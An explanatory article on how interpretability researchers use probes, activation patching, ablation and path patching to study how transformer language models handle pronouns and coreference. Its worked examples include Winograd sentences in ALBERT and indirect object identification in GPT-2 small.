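# How language models represent and resolve coreference: evidence from activation interventions

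## Coreference and how activation interventions test it

Coreference is the relation between expressions in a text that refer to the same entity. In "Mary was late because she missed her train", the words "Mary", "she" and "her" all refer to one person. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call each such expression a mention. A pronoun usually takes its reference from an earlier mention, its antecedent, so "Mary" is the antecedent of "she". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pronoun in simple cases refers to whatever its antecedent refers to. "Every male skier loves his mother" is harder, because "every male skier" names no particular person for "his" to refer to, and Jurafsky and Martin set such sentences aside. In computational work, two occurrences of the name "John" also corefer if they refer to the same man.

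Finding the antecedent is difficult because a text offers only cues. "She" normally needs a female antecedent and "they" a plural one, though using "they" for a company or a single person is also fairly common. Recency helps, because pronouns mostly refer to something from the last sentence or two. Sometimes resolving a pronoun requires knowledge of the world. In "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the council. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators, even though the grammar stays the same.

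Coreference involves two tasks for a language model that are easily confused. Pronoun selection means producing a suitable pronoun for an entity already mentioned. For example, after "When Mary arrived, Tom greeted", the model should continue with "her". Pronoun interpretation means working out which entity a pronoun refers to. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" refer to the road.

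These tasks require different information. To produce "her", a model needs only the gender of the person who arrived, so it could succeed without being able to tell Mary from another woman. Gender and number don't help it interpret "it", because the chicken and the road take the same pronoun. The tasks also differ in when the necessary information is available. A model that reads from left to right reaches "it" before "tired" or "wide", the word that identifies the referent. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that the representation of "it" may then have aspects of both candidates. An experimenter who examined such a model only at "it" would be looking before the model had enough information to resolve the pronoun.

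A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose a model continues the sentence about Tom with "her". It may have linked the missing word to Mary and retrieved her gender. It may also have detected only that a female name occurs somewhere in the text, or relied on how often "her" follows "greeted" when the subject is a man. Further prompts can rule out some of these procedures, but a model sometimes gives conflicting answers when the same question is worded differently. Models that perform equally well can also work differently inside. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained the same small network on a bracket-matching task from several random starting points, and one run reached comparable accuracy with a different layer performing the crucial step. To tell such procedures apart, researchers have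 to examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position, which is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own output, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector at "Mary" can therefore hold the name, its gender and its place in the sentence together.

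Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. In a left-to-right model, the head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the resulting weights to mix the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

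Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, which matters for coreference because a head can attend from "greeted" to "Mary" and copy only her gender.

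The other main component, the MLP or feedforward layer, transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. Any information about Mary at the last position must therefore have passed through at least one attention head, so the heads are a sensible place to start searching.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Subtracting the logit of "him" from the logit of "her" gives a logit difference, which is positive when the model favours "her". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that this is a natural unit because the residual stream is a sum. Each component that adds to the stream therefore also adds some amount to the logit difference, ignoring the normalisation steps between layers.

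### Reading activations: attention maps and probes

The first studies of coreference inside transformers read activations without altering them. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT, an early transformer that reads in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. The study tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a coreference system, taking the word that the head attended to most from a given mention as its choice of antecedent. One head, the fourth in layer 5, picked a correct antecedent 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention scored 27%, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word 52%, and a small rule-based system 69%. The result was striking because BERT had not been trained on coreference, although for pronouns alone the head (64%) did somewhat worse than the rules (70%).

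A large attention weight shows that a head mixes in a lot of some word's value vector, but not what that vector contains or whether any later layer uses it. For example, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token that marks the end of a text, yet their gradient measurements indicated that shifting this attention would hardly change the model's output. They interpreted the separator as a default target for heads whose usual function doesn't apply.

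Other researchers used probes, which are classifiers trained to recover some property from a model's activations. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze BERT and trained a probe to predict whether two expressions corefer from their vectors alone. They did the same for parts of speech, syntax and semantic roles, and compared which layers helped most with each task. Earlier layers helped most with parts of speech and later ones with coreference, much like the order of steps in the hand-built language systems of earlier decades. But many examples could be solved within the first few layers, which they attributed to shallow statistical shortcuts. A probe that does well on coreference may have learned partly from those shortcuts. They also cautioned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". A probe is separate from the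 model, so it can use information that the model itself never uses.

### Changing activations: patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a model uses some internal quantity by changing it and seeing what happens to the output. The most common method is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. It requires two inputs that differ only in one detail, which changes the correct answer.

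1. Run the model on one input, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the other input, the base, and record its output.
3. Run the base input again, but at one chosen place (say, the output of one head at the last token) overwrite the activation with the one saved from the source run. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the result with the unaltered base run.
5. Repeat for other heads, layers and positions.

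If the output moves towards the source answer, the replaced activation carried something that separates the two inputs and that the rest of the model responds to. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{base}}{\text{source} - \text{base}}$$

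with a logit difference in each place. A recovery of 0 leaves the base output as it was and a recovery of 1 reproduces the source output. Nothing confines the number to that range. The formula is still in current use: *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies it to models that read values off bar charts, and deliberately does not clip results that fall outside 0 and 1.

Ablation is a cruder method in which the experimenter sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, rather than replacing it with one from a second input, and checks whether the model's performance drops. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, so setting it there may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use (the average is a little better). Ablation also removes everything the activation carried. In their example, "The Colosseum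 is in", ablating a component may make the answer "Rome" less likely because the component carried the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language.

Sharma and colleagues combined probes with interventions on a task whose relevant variables they could compute exactly. Their networks were given strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), and had to supply the right closing bracket. This requires identifying the most recent bracket that is still open, but doesn't strictly require the depth (the number of brackets open at that moment) or the distance between two brackets in the nesting tree. On four harder versions of the task, a probe still accounted for 71% to 89% of the variance in depth. Removing the probe's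 depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a 0-to-1 scale, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

The dissociation is real, though less clean than it looks from those numbers. Distance, the other quantity that seemed to have no causal role, was barely decodable in the base model, with a correlation of 0.35 between the probe's estimates and the true values. And when Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from the query and key vectors instead of the residual stream, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing them from the residual stream plausibly had less effect because the probes read the output of the final block, after attention had already been computed. A probe also recovered the identity of the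 open bracket from the residual stream with perfect accuracy, but deleting it there mattered far less than blocking the attention link. So a quantity can be called causally unimportant only at a given place and under a given intervention. These networks also had only two layers, with one head per layer.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested larger models, six from the Pythia family with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training each. Probes separated the target variable almost perfectly at every size from the earliest stage (step 1,000). Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations to see if the answer would shift. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions. The intervention added only one direction at one place, and Xun presents it as a test of whether a direction that works for reading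 a variable from the activations also works for writing it into them. The models may use the variable in some other form. But anyone who finds a pronoun's antecedent with a probe and concludes that the model resolves the pronoun that way is making the same inference that failed here.

### A worked example, and what it leaves open

The following case is invented. The source input is "When Mary arrived, Tom greeted", and the model's logit for "her" exceeds its logit for "him" by 3. The base input has "Mark" in place of "Mary", and the logit difference is −2. The experimenter runs the base input again with the output of one attention head, at the last token, copied from the source run. The logit difference is now +0.5. The recovery is

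$$\frac{0.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{2.5}{5} = 50\%$$

so the head's output restores half of the gap between the two runs.

Recoveries measured one component at a time need not add up to 100%, because components interact, so this result doesn't show that the head is responsible for half of the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda saw such an interaction when they studied how GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, recalls facts. When they patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time.

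The 50% is also hard to interpret because a patch can produce apparent recovery just by damaging the model. If a patch destroyed the model's ability to choose between "her" and "him", the logit difference would be 0, and the formula would give a recovery of 40%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that because the base run strongly favours one answer, indiscriminate damage looks like movement towards the other. They suggest inspecting the two logits separately. If the logit for "her" has risen, the patch has probably brought in information. A fall in the logit for "him" alone may only mean that the patch broke something.

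Even if the head passes that check, the patch may have transferred only gender, because Mary and Mark differ in gender as well as identity. A head that passes on only "female" would raise "her" just as much as a head that singles out Mary. The experimenter can test this by using a third input, "When Susan arrived, Tom greeted", as the source. If that patch restores the same 50%, the effect did not require information specific to Mary. The head may still carry such information, since a score that compares "her" with "him" cannot distinguish between two women. A test of identity needs an output that differs between Mary and Susan, such as a name or a fact that the text has stated about only one of them. It also helps to replace only part of the vector, and methods such as Distributed Alignment Search look for the directions within an activation that carry one variable.

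The original experiment is therefore decent evidence about pronoun selection, but it establishes very little about pronoun interpretation. The same problem comes up wherever two properties change together. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, had to separate the letter of the correct option from its content. It used two kinds of altered prompt, one that swapped the letter and one that swapped the content. Citing earlier work, it observes more generally that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

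### How the input pair, the metric and the direction change the result

Patching can only detect what differs between the source and the base. In the invented example, Mary and Mark appear in the same position in their sentences, so a head that carried "the person named right after 'When'" would produce the same vector in both runs. Patching it would have no effect, however much the model relied on it.

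Heimersheim and Nanda work through such cases with a text that opens "John and Mary went to the store". In the second sentence, John hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, so the natural next word is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The edit affects both which name is correct and whether that name came first or second in the opening phrase. If the experimenter also reverses the opening to "Mary and John", the right answer is still "John", but it now comes second, as "Mary" did in the original. Patching between the original and this version can detect information about the correct name but not about its position.

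Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter in GPT-2 small, using sentences of the same kind. Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered the repeated name and scored the results by logit difference, patching detected only one of the three. When they altered the other two name positions instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

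The results also depend on how researchers alter the input. Some add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of swapping in other words. Zhang and Nanda found that with noise, the name movers split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas on intact sentences they gave 0.58 to the correct one. Restoring an important group of earlier heads returned the model to its normal answer after a word swap, but moved it only about halfway back after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study as well as removing the information, and they recommend swaps wherever a suitable word exists. They call their evidence for this explanation tentative, but the discrepancy appeared in several tasks.

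The size of the effect also depends on the metric. In the invented example, converting the logit differences into probabilities over just the two pronouns gives "her" 95% in the source run, 12% in the base run and 62% after the patch, so the recovery is 60% instead of 50%. If the experimenter counts only which pronoun is more likely, the same patch has a complete effect, because the logit difference of +0.5 favors "her". A slightly weaker head that brought the difference to −0.1 would have no effect by that measure, although it recovers 38% of the gap in logit difference.

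Probability can also miss heads that work against the correct answer. Patching in such a head's activation from the source run should lower the probability of the relevant name, but in Zhang and Nanda's base runs that probability already averaged 0.03, so it had almost no room to fall. Probability therefore missed one of the two known heads of this type, while logit difference detected both. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, but they advise researchers to compute several metrics, since doing so takes little extra work and disagreements between metrics are informative.

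The last choice is the direction of patching. Copying activations from an intact input into an altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the intact activations are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits that these tests can disagree. If a model produces "her" only when two heads both supply the right signal, restoring one head does nothing because the other is still wrong, but disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one works, but disrupting one does nothing because the other still supplies the signal.

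Researchers have found backup heads in real models that take over when the usual ones are disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the replacement made up about 70% of the lost contribution. This is a reason to be wary of null results. The output can stay unchanged even when the disabled head carried the information, if that head needed a partner or had a substitute. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was encoded elsewhere, which is a fair first reading but not the only possible explanation.

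Positive results also need careful interpretation, particularly late in the network. A head's saved output reflects everything that earlier layers did with the source input, so restoring it can bring back the right answer even if those layers computed that answer. In the bracket networks, patching the residual stream after the second layer's attention gave exactly 100% recovery. Sharma and colleagues note that this was inevitable, since the remaining steps could only reproduce the source output. The informative result was that patching just before that attention step gave essentially no recovery. The boundary is seldom so sharp in a large model, and distinguishing a head that computes the answer from one that passes it on usually takes path patching, which limits the change to chosen routes between components.

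## Resolving a pronoun from world knowledge: Winograd sentences in ALBERT

In the invented example about Mary and Mark, gender and identity changed together, so a patch could succeed by transferring gender alone. Winograd sentences avoid that problem because both candidates take the same pronoun. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. Changing the last word to "available" makes "he" refer to George. To resolve the pronoun from that word, a reader has to know that someone who tries to call may fail and that the other person may be busy.

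Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, traced how information about that last word reaches the position where a model chooses between the two names. They studied pronoun interpretation indirectly, by replacing the pronoun with a mask and comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "Paul" and "George" there.

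### The Winograd Schema Challenge and WinoGrande

Winograd sentences are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Hector Levesque and colleagues turned them into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, and proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test. The usual version has 273 items. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for these items: people should find them easy, word meaning alone shouldn't make one candidate fit the pronoun's context better than the other, and searching large text collections shouldn't reveal the answer.

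According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on Winograd sentences scored 57.1% in 2018, and a year later a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) with extra training for the task scored 90.1%. Many researchers doubted that the improvement reflected common sense. Some items were solvable from word statistics, and many had leaked onto the web. Gevers and colleagues cite a count that found 58.2% of the items in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) altered the items in seven controlled ways and found that models and people reacted quite differently.

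WinoGrande was a response to these doubts. It contains about 44,000 crowdsourced problems with a blank instead of a pronoun. An algorithm removed items that a model could solve from word associations. Most of the sentences in the ALBERT study come from WinoGrande.

### Four versions of each pair

Yamakoshi and colleagues started with 70 sentences from the original challenge and 9,248 from the filtered part of WinoGrande. They needed both sentences of each pair, but the filtering had often removed one. They also needed a fixed order (two nouns, pronoun, verb, cue word) and a verb that shows whether its subject is singular or plural. This left 200 pairs, 162 of them from WinoGrande. They adjusted the wording so that both sentences in a pair had the same number of tokens, because a swap requires each position to have a counterpart.

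Each pair appears in four conditions:

| Condition | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Context cue | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available |
| Context plus syntax | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful | They tried to call George but ___ wasn't available |
| Syntax only | They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___ | They tried to call George but ___ wasn't ___ |
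| Synonym control | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available |

In the syntax-only condition, a second mask hides the cue word, so the model can only use whether the verb is singular or plural. The synonym control replaces the cue word with a synonym, which leaves the answer unchanged. If swapping activations between the two versions of the sentence changed the model's choice, the method would be detecting word differences unrelated to who "he" is.

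### Strict and weak accuracy

Call the correct noun for the first sentence $N_A$ and the correct noun for the second $N_B$. For each sentence $s$, let

$$y(s) = \frac{P(N_A \mid s)}{P(N_B \mid s)}$$

be the model's preference for $N_A$ at the masked position. The model passes the strict test if $y(s_A) > 1$ and $y(s_B) < 1$, which means that it prefers the right noun in both sentences. It passes the weak test if $y(s_A) > y(s_B)$. In that case the cue has moved its preference in the right direction, even if it prefers Paul both times. A model that ignores the cue scores 0% on the strict test, and chance on the weak test is 50%.

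The best open model they tested was ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT that also reads in both directions. It passed the strict test on 31.5% of the context-cue pairs and the weak test on 81.5%. The strict score is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing at random on each sentence, so the weak score is better evidence that the model responds to the cue. RoBERTa-large scored 12.5% on the strict test and 70.0% on the weak test. (The 90.1% from 2019 came from a model trained specifically for the task, and it was scored on individual sentences rather than pairs.) ALBERT-xxlarge did far better when the verb was the only cue, scoring 88.5% on the strict test and 100% on the weak test.

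The 199 human participants scored 94.1% on the strict test. Their accuracy on single sentences was only 87%, probably because the pair score pools about 20 answers per sentence, so individual mistakes cancel out.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 51.0% strict, or 67.3% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) reports results for newer models on the English WinoGrande test set, where the published human score is 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6%, and GPT-5 83.5% with its reasoning mode off. These are scores on single sentences, so they aren't comparable with strict scores on pairs. With scores this high, the test has little room to measure further progress, because Ojastu and colleagues judged 89 of its 1,767 items ambiguous or mislabelled.

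The original challenge is nearly solved too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed flawed items from a set of 200, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3 of the remaining 195 wrong. But most of the models they tested failed on a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink". Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, finds that language models with strong benchmark scores often fail when the evaluation changes slightly. High accuracy therefore doesn't show what a model does with the cue, which the interventions on ALBERT address.

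### Measuring the effect of a swap

The method is activation patching between the two sentences of a pair. With "successful" as the base and "available" as the source, a patch that carries the relevant information should move the model from Paul towards George. Yamakoshi and colleagues measure the effect as an odds ratio, the preference for the right noun before the patch divided by the same preference after it:

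$$E = \frac{y_{\text{pre}}}{y_{\text{post}}}$$

An $E$ above 1 means the replaced activation was helping the model reach the right answer, and an $E$ below 1 means it was hindering the model. The effect is an average over both directions, so each sentence serves once as the base and once as the source.

Here is an invented example. In the "successful" sentence the model gives Paul a probability of 0.30 and George 0.10, so the preference is 3. In the "available" sentence it gives them 0.20 and 0.40, so the preference for Paul is 0.5, and the pair passes the strict test. The experimenter now patches one vector into the "successful" run, and the probabilities become 0.24 and 0.16. The preference falls to 1.5, and

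$$E = \frac{3}{1.5} = 2, \qquad \log E \approx 0.69.$$

A patch that made the model behave exactly as it does on the "available" sentence would give $E = 3/0.5 = 6$, or about 1.79 on the log scale. The invented patch's log value is about 39% of that.

For one-token names, $\log E$ is the change in the logit difference between "Paul" and "George", because the softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. Unlike the recovery score, $\log E$ isn't divided by the gap between the two runs, so a pair on which the model has strong preferences can contribute more to the average. The ratio also doesn't depend on how likely the two names are overall, so probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 give the same preference as 0.30 and 0.10. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measure vulnerable to noise.

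### From the cue word to the candidate nouns

They focused on ALBERT-xxlarge partly for its score and partly for its unusual design. It has 12 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every layer uses the same weights. Head 8 in layer 3 is therefore the same head as head 8 in layer 10, applied to different input, so it makes sense to follow one head through the network.

The main analysis includes only pairs that ALBERT got strictly right in both the context-cue and syntax-only conditions. The reported statistics imply that 58 of the 200 pairs qualified. The results therefore describe how ALBERT resolves the pronoun when it succeeds, although the effects were similar for pairs that were only weakly correct.

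The first experiment replaced the whole vector at one token in one layer. Swaps at the cue word had a large effect on the answer in the early layers, inevitably, since replacing that vector at the start amounts to replacing the word. The effect began to fade around layer 9, which suggests that other positions held much of the information by then. Swaps at the masked position had a significant effect from layer 6, swaps at the remaining words and punctuation from layer 7, and swaps at the two candidate nouns from layer 9. In the sentence about Paul and George, the early effects outside the cue word appeared at "tried to call" and at a comma. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the comma may serve as a neutral place to collect information about the phrase.

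They interpret the pattern as a relay in which information stays at the cue word until the middle layers, gathers at other tokens, and then reaches the candidate nouns, where it guides attention from the masked position. The masked position responded one layer before the other tokens did, which doesn't fit this order perfectly, so some of the information probably goes there directly. But the candidate nouns clearly matter, since even at layer 11 a swap at those nouns had a larger effect than a swap at the masked position.

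### What the individual heads do

The second experiment replaced vectors inside single heads: the query, key or value at a token, or the head's output there.

Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect on the answer when their output was the thing replaced, in at least one layer and at one kind of position. Under a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), 11 remained. Yamakoshi and colleagues single out five:

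| Head | Vector and position | Layer | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | value at the cue word | 6 | sends cue information to other tokens |
| 8 | value at the cue word | 10 | sends cue information to other tokens |
| 45 | output at the candidate nouns | 8 | brings cue information to the candidates |
| 53 | output at the candidate nouns | 11 | brings cue information to the candidates |
| 60 | key at the candidate nouns | final | makes the masked position attend to one candidate |

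Like the BERT head that Clark and colleagues used as a coreference system, head 60 picks out an antecedent with its attention. But here, swapping in keys from the other sentence changed the model's answer, which shows that the head's attention affects the output.

The five heads don't form a simple chain. The effect listed for head 8 is at layer 10, later than the effect for head 45, which supposedly passes the information on. This is possible because a head can act in several layers. In the example sentence, head 8 affected the comma around layer 8 and the masked position a few layers later. Yamakoshi and colleagues inferred the links between heads from matching positions and layers. They did not use path patching to test whether, for example, head 45's output changes head 60's keys. They call the resulting graph preliminary.

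RoBERTa-large showed a similar pattern across layers. Information also travelled from the cue to the mask in smaller models, but the route through the candidate nouns and other tokens appeared only in the larger ones. That route isn't enough to do well, since ALBERT-large has it and passes the weak test on only 57% of pairs, about the same as ALBERT-base, which lacks it.

### The shorter route for number agreement

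ALBERT does not seem to resolve every pronoun this way. In the syntax-only condition, where only "weren't" or "wasn't" distinguished the sentences, swaps at the masked position had the largest effect from about layer 7 onwards, and effects elsewhere were much weaker. Head 8 was active here too, but it mainly moved information directly from the verb to the mask. When both cues were present, swaps at the masked position again had the largest effect from about layer 7, so the model seems to use this direct route whenever it can.

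Across all the active heads, effects specific to the context cue tended to appear in earlier layers and at the "other" tokens, while effects specific to syntax tended to appear at the mask. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe this comparison as highly exploratory. Distance may explain part of the difference, since the verb is right next to the mask and the cue word comes later. Still, it is good evidence that ALBERT handles the two cues in partly different ways, which could not have been learned from its answers alone.

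### Does ALBERT represent the situation?

Psychologists call a reader's representation of the entities and relations that a text implies without stating a "situation model". For Paul and George, it would include the possibilities that Paul's attempt to call fails and that George is unable to answer, but not the question of whether Paul is available or George is successful. Yamakoshi and colleagues propose that ALBERT builds a rudimentary representation of this kind. They argue that information about a verb's number can pass directly to the mask, whereas "successful" has to be combined with information from elsewhere in the sentence before it makes either man the more likely referent.

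The main objection is that the model could rely on lexical shortcuts. Someone who sees only "___ was tasty" will choose "pie" over "boat" without knowing what happened. The interventions may have traced that kind of association between words.

Yamakoshi and colleagues raise this objection and reply that they used the filtered part of WinoGrande. They also tested their own sentences by comparing the model's initial vector for the cue word with its initial vectors for the two nouns. Choosing the more similar noun gave the right answer to both sentences in only 15.5% of the pairs, or 16.5% with another similarity measure. This method solved 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got strictly right in the context-cue condition.

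That rules out the simplest shortcut for most of the pairs, but not associations that depend on more than two words. ALBERT may have learned that "successful" tends to describe the subject of "tried", which would solve the example without any representation of a phone call. The initial vectors wouldn't reveal such a pattern, because they don't yet contain any information about the rest of the sentence. The synonym control can't distinguish this pattern from a situation model either. "Accessible" and "available" presumably have much the same associations, so swapping one for the other should have no effect in either case. Both the learned association and a situation model would also have to combine information from different parts of the sentence.

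The experiment shows that ALBERT integrates the cue with its context, but not what the integrated representation contains. One test would be to patch the comma's vector from "George tried to call Paul, but ___ wasn't successful" into the same sentence with the names swapped. If the vector encodes the role of caller, the answer should remain Paul. If it encodes the caller's name, the answer should change to George. The caller is also the first man mentioned, so a further version would have to separate the two. Even a positive result would leave it unclear how much world knowledge was involved. Yamakoshi and colleagues accept that resolving a pronoun may require only an extremely minimal situation model, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a situation model.

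### Why 23 heads is not a count of the heads that matter

The experiments changed one site at a time, which distorts the count of heads in two ways. Suppose two heads must both carry the cue for the model to prefer Paul, and together they raise the log preference by 2. Swapping either one removes the whole effect, so each gets a score of 2, and the scores add up to 4 even though the heads jointly contribute only 2. Yamakoshi and colleagues call this overcounting a synergy. If the heads are instead redundant, like the backup heads mentioned earlier, either is enough by itself, so both get a score of 0, although swapping them together would remove the full 2.

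Some of the 23 heads may therefore matter only in combination, and some of the other 41 may matter without showing any effect. Testing every combination is impossible. ALBERT-xxlarge has 768 choices of head and layer, which form 294,528 pairs, not counting token positions or larger groups.

Yamakoshi and colleagues did run one joint test, in which they swapped the attention outputs of a given layer and all earlier layers together. This largely reproduced the results from swapping whole vectors, which supports the view that attention heads carry the cue to the other positions. The test doesn't identify which heads are redundant, and for that they point to optimisation methods that search for good combinations. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) is a later method of this type. It assigns every head an adjustable gate and fits all the gates at once, so that heads that help with a task stay active and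 heads that interfere are suppressed. The paper applies it to models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical, commonsense and syntactic tasks. Since a gate only scales a head's output, it can show that a head is needed but not what information the head carries.

### Where a left-to-right model could resolve the pronoun

As with the chicken and the road, a left-to-right model reaches "he" before the word that settles its reference. The two sentences about Paul and George are identical until that word, so the model's activations at "Paul", "George", "tried" and "he" are identical too. The model doesn't revise them later. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025), which proposes a form of attention that updates keys as more text arrives, explains that in standard causal attention a token's key stays the same however the text continues. Patching the activations at "he" from one sentence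 into the other would therefore have no effect.

This rules out part of the mechanism found in ALBERT. Heads 45 and 53 bring information about the cue to the candidate nouns, and no head in a left-to-right model can do that when the cue comes after them. The model has to combine the information at the cue word or later. For example, the position of "successful" could attend back to "tried" and the two names, or a later token could gather information from all of these words. Head 60's final step, in which attention selects one of the candidates, could still occur in some form, but the candidates' keys would be the same in both sentences, so the query would have to determine which candidate is selected.

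The experiment would also need to measure the answer at a different position. An experimenter could add a question after the sentence, as Yamakoshi and colleagues did for GPT-4, or insert each name in turn and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow. Researchers often score WinoGrande the second way, but this measures how plausible "wasn't successful" is after each name and doesn't require the model to choose between the names. Gevers and colleagues instead paraphrased WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came last. An invented example is "Paul tried to call George, and the one who wasn't successful was". The cue then comes before the choice, so an experimenter could trace how information from the cue reaches the final token.

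All ten models that Gevers and colleagues tested did worse on the paraphrases. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues attribute little of the models' WinoGrande performance to memorisation and conclude that the benchmark overestimates reasoning ability. But their scoring method changed along with the sentences, which may account for some of the drop. Moving the blank matters for intervention research because it may also change how the model solves the problem.

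There is some evidence that the two kinds of model treat cues differently even when every cue comes before the pronoun. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) found that when selecting a pronoun in texts with several cues, models like BERT relied more on the earlier cues, while left-to-right models relied more on the later ones.

No published study seems to have repeated the Winograd interventions in a left-to-right model. The closest later work is *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which patches activations in GPT-2 and Qwen3 models as they predict a singular or plural pronoun. In that task the relevant cues come before the pronoun, so the results can't show how a model resolves a pronoun when the deciding word comes after it.

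## Choosing between two names: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Testing links like those proposed between ALBERT's heads requires path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace a simpler choice between two names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The task has no pronouns, so it tests neither pronoun selection nor pronoun interpretation, and researchers disagree about whether it tests coreference. But it suits a left-to-right model because everything the model needs comes before the choice.

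GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from templates, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a head, every later component can respond to the change. If replacing the output of a head in layer 8 makes the model stop preferring "Mary", the head may have been raising the logit of "Mary" directly, or it may have been doing so indirectly by influencing where a head in layer 9 attends. Path patching separates these effects by keeping the outputs of the other heads fixed.

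The base input is the sentence about Mary and John. The source input has the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", so no name repeats. The experimenter chooses a head as the sender and either the input to a later head or the final residual stream as the receiver.

1. Run the model on both inputs and save the output of every head.
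2. Run the base input again. Give the sender its output from the source run, and hold all other heads at their outputs from the base run. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the vector that arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the base input one last time, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded vector. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered base run, and average over many sentences.

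Because the heads in step 2 are frozen, the recorded vector reflects only the sender's influence through the residual stream and MLPs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is a later head's query, the result is the sender's effect on the logits from changing where that head attends.

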